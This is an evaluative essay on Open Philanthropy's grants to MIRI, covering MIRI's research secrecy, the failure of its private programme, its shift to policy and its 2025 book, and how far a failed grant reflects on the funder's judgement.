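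Soares's main reason for secrecy was that an idea that makes AI safer might also help people build powerful AI sooner, and nobody can easily tell in advance which ideas will do this. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower limit for every number in a calculation, so that the user knows how large the rounding error can be. It does not make computers faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to developing the machine learning that can. MIRI did not know which of the two its own theory would resemble.

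Soares's other reasons were more practical. Researchers reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where they could develop an idea before considering its dangers. Writing papers took time, and he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and misunderstood their purpose.

He also listed the drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less useful criticism, and would have more trouble raising money because donors could not see whether the work deserved support. He thought MIRI could now accept these drawbacks, partly because money was less of a constraint. MIRI had raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016. About 42 percent of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency, and about a fifth was Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million.

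MIRI's secrecy about its main research made it harder for Open Philanthropy to apply its own test. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had asked for a case that was easier to evaluate, but it made its two largest yearly commitments while that research was secret. MIRI may have shown Open Philanthropy's staff some of the private work, but other donors had to rely on MIRI's own account of it.

### The end of the research programme

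In December 2020, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* that the private project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Progress had been too slow, given how soon they feared AGI might arrive. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the project. Soares was no more optimistic about the approaches of other groups.

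The admission is credible because MIRI had a strong incentive to describe the outcome more gently. But Soares was asking whether the project could make the first AGI safe, and research that falls well short of that can still be useful. His assessment also did not cover the Agent Foundations agenda, which had its own small team.

That team and its associates had continued to publish. MIRI singled out two results from 2020, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism. Most theories assume a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings, but Garrabrant treats the boundary as one of many ways to divide up a situation. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when every hypothesis the reasoner can consider may be false. One of the advisers had raised much the same problem in 2016. In 2020 a logic journal also published a revised version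 of Kosoy's draft on optimal predictors, which was one of the five items reviewed in 2016.

MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communication would now probably come before research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Bourgon wrote that the alignment field, "including at MIRI", had made little progress compared with what was needed and was very unlikely to succeed in time. The public had been more receptive than MIRI expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT and an article in *TIME* in which Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Bourgon thought an international halt was also very unlikely, but more likely to work than any other plan.

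One colleague, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and wanted more technical work that regulators could use, for example on safety standards.

The Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024. According to MIRI, Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic that this kind of work would produce significant results in the time available. MIRI considered giving the team a different focus or sponsoring it as a separate group, but decided to part ways. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for over a month.

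### The book and the campaign

MIRI's main project in 2025 was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die, but that governments can still prevent this. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, the book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Its endorsers included the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former US Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Some journalists called it a must-read, and others dismissed it.

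MIRI also reported that several members of Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence. MIRI made both statements in an appeal for donations. Producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned.

MIRI's governance team drafted an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence and took part in working groups on the European Union's code of practice for AI. MIRI expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, which by then included most of its governance work. According to MIRI, the large donations early that year roughly tripled its reserves. MIRI lists among its 2026 output AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis, and a memo collecting Chinese statements in favour of cooperation on AI. In October, Tech Times UK's *AI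 Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reported that Soares, now MIRI's president, thought AI could cause human extinction within a decade. He said he had not paid into his retirement account for ten years.

### The reasons of 2016 after ten years

Open Philanthropy's first reason for the grant was that MIRI's research might be worth more than it seemed. In its reviews of these years, MIRI does not name any real AI system that its theory has made safer. Soares wrote in 2018 that theories such as logical induction were not supposed to have practical uses yet. MIRI did get some of the academic recognition its critics said it lacked. It reported that a philosophy journal had accepted a paper on decision theory by Soares and the philosopher Ben Levinstein.

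People still disagree about whether deconfusion is worth paying for. The best example in its favour is probably inner alignment, the problem that training may produce a machine whose own goals differ from the goal it was trained on. Evolution, for example, selected people for spreading their genes, but people invented birth control. MIRI announced a paper on this problem in 2018, by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others. In 2020 Hubinger, by then at MIRI, used the idea to compare eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI, most of them based on machine learning. Yudkowsky had told Open Philanthropy to expect this kind of progress, in which a simple idea makes a problem easier to see. But the idea did not come from any of the five items under review, and nobody can say how much of it was due to Open Philanthropy's money.

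The second reason was that MIRI would bring more people into the field. In 2017 MIRI hired five research staff, ran a summer programme with the Center for Applied Rationality, and held workshops on three research agendas, one of them Christiano's. Open Philanthropy's separate $150,000 retraining grant was meant to provide stipends and guidance to programmers who wanted to move into AI safety. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other groups, including Redwood Research, which does experimental work on AI safety.

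However, MIRI grew more slowly than it had hoped. It had aimed to add ten research staff in 2018 and 2019, but MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) counted three so far and predicted six to eight by the end of 2019. Several left after the private project failed. It is unknown how many of these people would have worked on AI safety anyway, since many already cared about the subject when MIRI found them.

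The third reason was that the research might improve. Logical induction is evidence for this, but it appeared within weeks of the grant, so MIRI had done the work before it received the money. After that, the machine learning agenda faded, and MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme that replaced it. Outsiders cannot say whether the private work was better than the 2016 papers, because they have not seen it.

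Open Philanthropy also expected MIRI to do good in ways that were hard to predict. MIRI's bestselling book and conversations with members of Congress were hard to predict, but most organisations that survive for ten years do something nobody foresaw. Whether these did good depends on whether a halt to advanced AI is a good idea. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had also worried that MIRI's way of communicating put researchers off, and communication is now MIRI's main work. In the online discussion of the changes in 2024, one commenter argued that MIRI ignored its strongest technical critics and would lose credibility among AI researchers. Another replied that it had published more debates with its critics than almost any other group in the field.

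The link between the grants and the campaign is indirect. Open Philanthropy paid for MIRI's research, and its last grant was for 2020 and 2021, before the change of mission. But Open Philanthropy provided about two-thirds of the money MIRI reported for 2020, which probably helped MIRI survive while it looked for a new plan. The 2016 grant is harder to connect to anything MIRI did later, because it made up only about a fifth of the $2.29 million MIRI raised that year, and MIRI had enough in reserve to carry on without it.

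### The 20-year forecast

In 2016 the advisers agreed that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, AI has not yet changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did, but the leading systems are all products of deep learning, and they can now do original mathematics. One of MIRI's 2026 memos was about an internal OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry on its own. The advisers' condition looks much more likely to be met than it did in 2016. MIRI's own researchers also came to expect this, and in an autumn 2023 poll their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years, in 2032.

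When MIRI let the Agent Foundations team go, its leaders said the work would not be ready in time, much as the advisers had, but they drew a different conclusion. The advisers generally thought safety researchers should work closely with machine learning systems. Soares and Yudkowsky think that nobody understands such systems well enough to make a superintelligent one safe, and that most current safety research avoids the hardest part of the problem. If they are right, fast progress makes the lack of theory more dangerous, because powerful machines will arrive before anyone understands them.

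This is a strong argument for slowing AI down, but it supports funding the theory only if the theory can still be finished in time. Some of the people who discussed MIRI's decision in 2024 thought it could. One said the benefit of a pause is having time to use, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting research that a pause would make useful. Another wanted work on the theory to continue so that AI systems could help complete it.

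The second suggestion looks more plausible in 2026, now that AI can settle open mathematical questions. If AI can prove theorems easily, the scarce skill is choosing which ones are worth proving, which MIRI always said was its strength. But somebody still has to show that solving the mathematical problem would make a real system safer. Most of the advisers doubted that in 2016, and faster proofs don't address their doubt.

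### Judging a bet by its result

Suppose a good risky grant has a 10 percent chance of success, roughly the chance Dewey gave MIRI's theory in 2017, and a bad one has a 2 percent chance. If someone thought the MIRI grant was equally likely to be either and then learned that it failed, the probability that it was good would drop only from 50 to 48 percent, because good grants fail 90 percent of the time and bad ones 98 percent. A success would have raised it to 83 percent.

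One failure is therefore almost no evidence about the funder's judgement, but many failures would be strong evidence. If 50 separate grants of the same kind all failed, the probability that the funder was choosing good bets would be about 1 percent. MIRI's four grants are not four separate tests, because they all depended on the same people and much the same ideas. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* puts the funder's total giving at about $7 billion, and the $14.6 million for MIRI is about 0.2 percent of that.

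The reason for a failure also matters, but MIRI's secrecy makes it hard to determine. If MIRI carried out a promising idea badly, Open Philanthropy was wrong about the team. If the theory was flawed, the sceptical advisers were right. If the problem was too hard, the grant may have been a reasonable attempt that didn't work. Soares himself could not tell which it was in 2020. Published results would at least have let other researchers form a view.

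The result is also not final, because other people are continuing some of the research without MIRI. The Israeli nonprofit ALTER, for example, continued work on infra-Bayesianism and was turning it into a separate project at the time of its annual report (ALTER 2024). Such work may lead nowhere, or someone may find a use for it long after the grants.

Open Philanthropy could settle some of this itself. It wrote in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that some of its early grants were now old enough to show material signs of impact, but neither it nor the former staff who made the MIRI grants appear to have published a similar look back at MIRI. It would be most useful for them to disclose what chance of success they had in mind in 2016 and how much of its private research MIRI showed them before the 2019 and 2020 grants, since outsiders never saw either.
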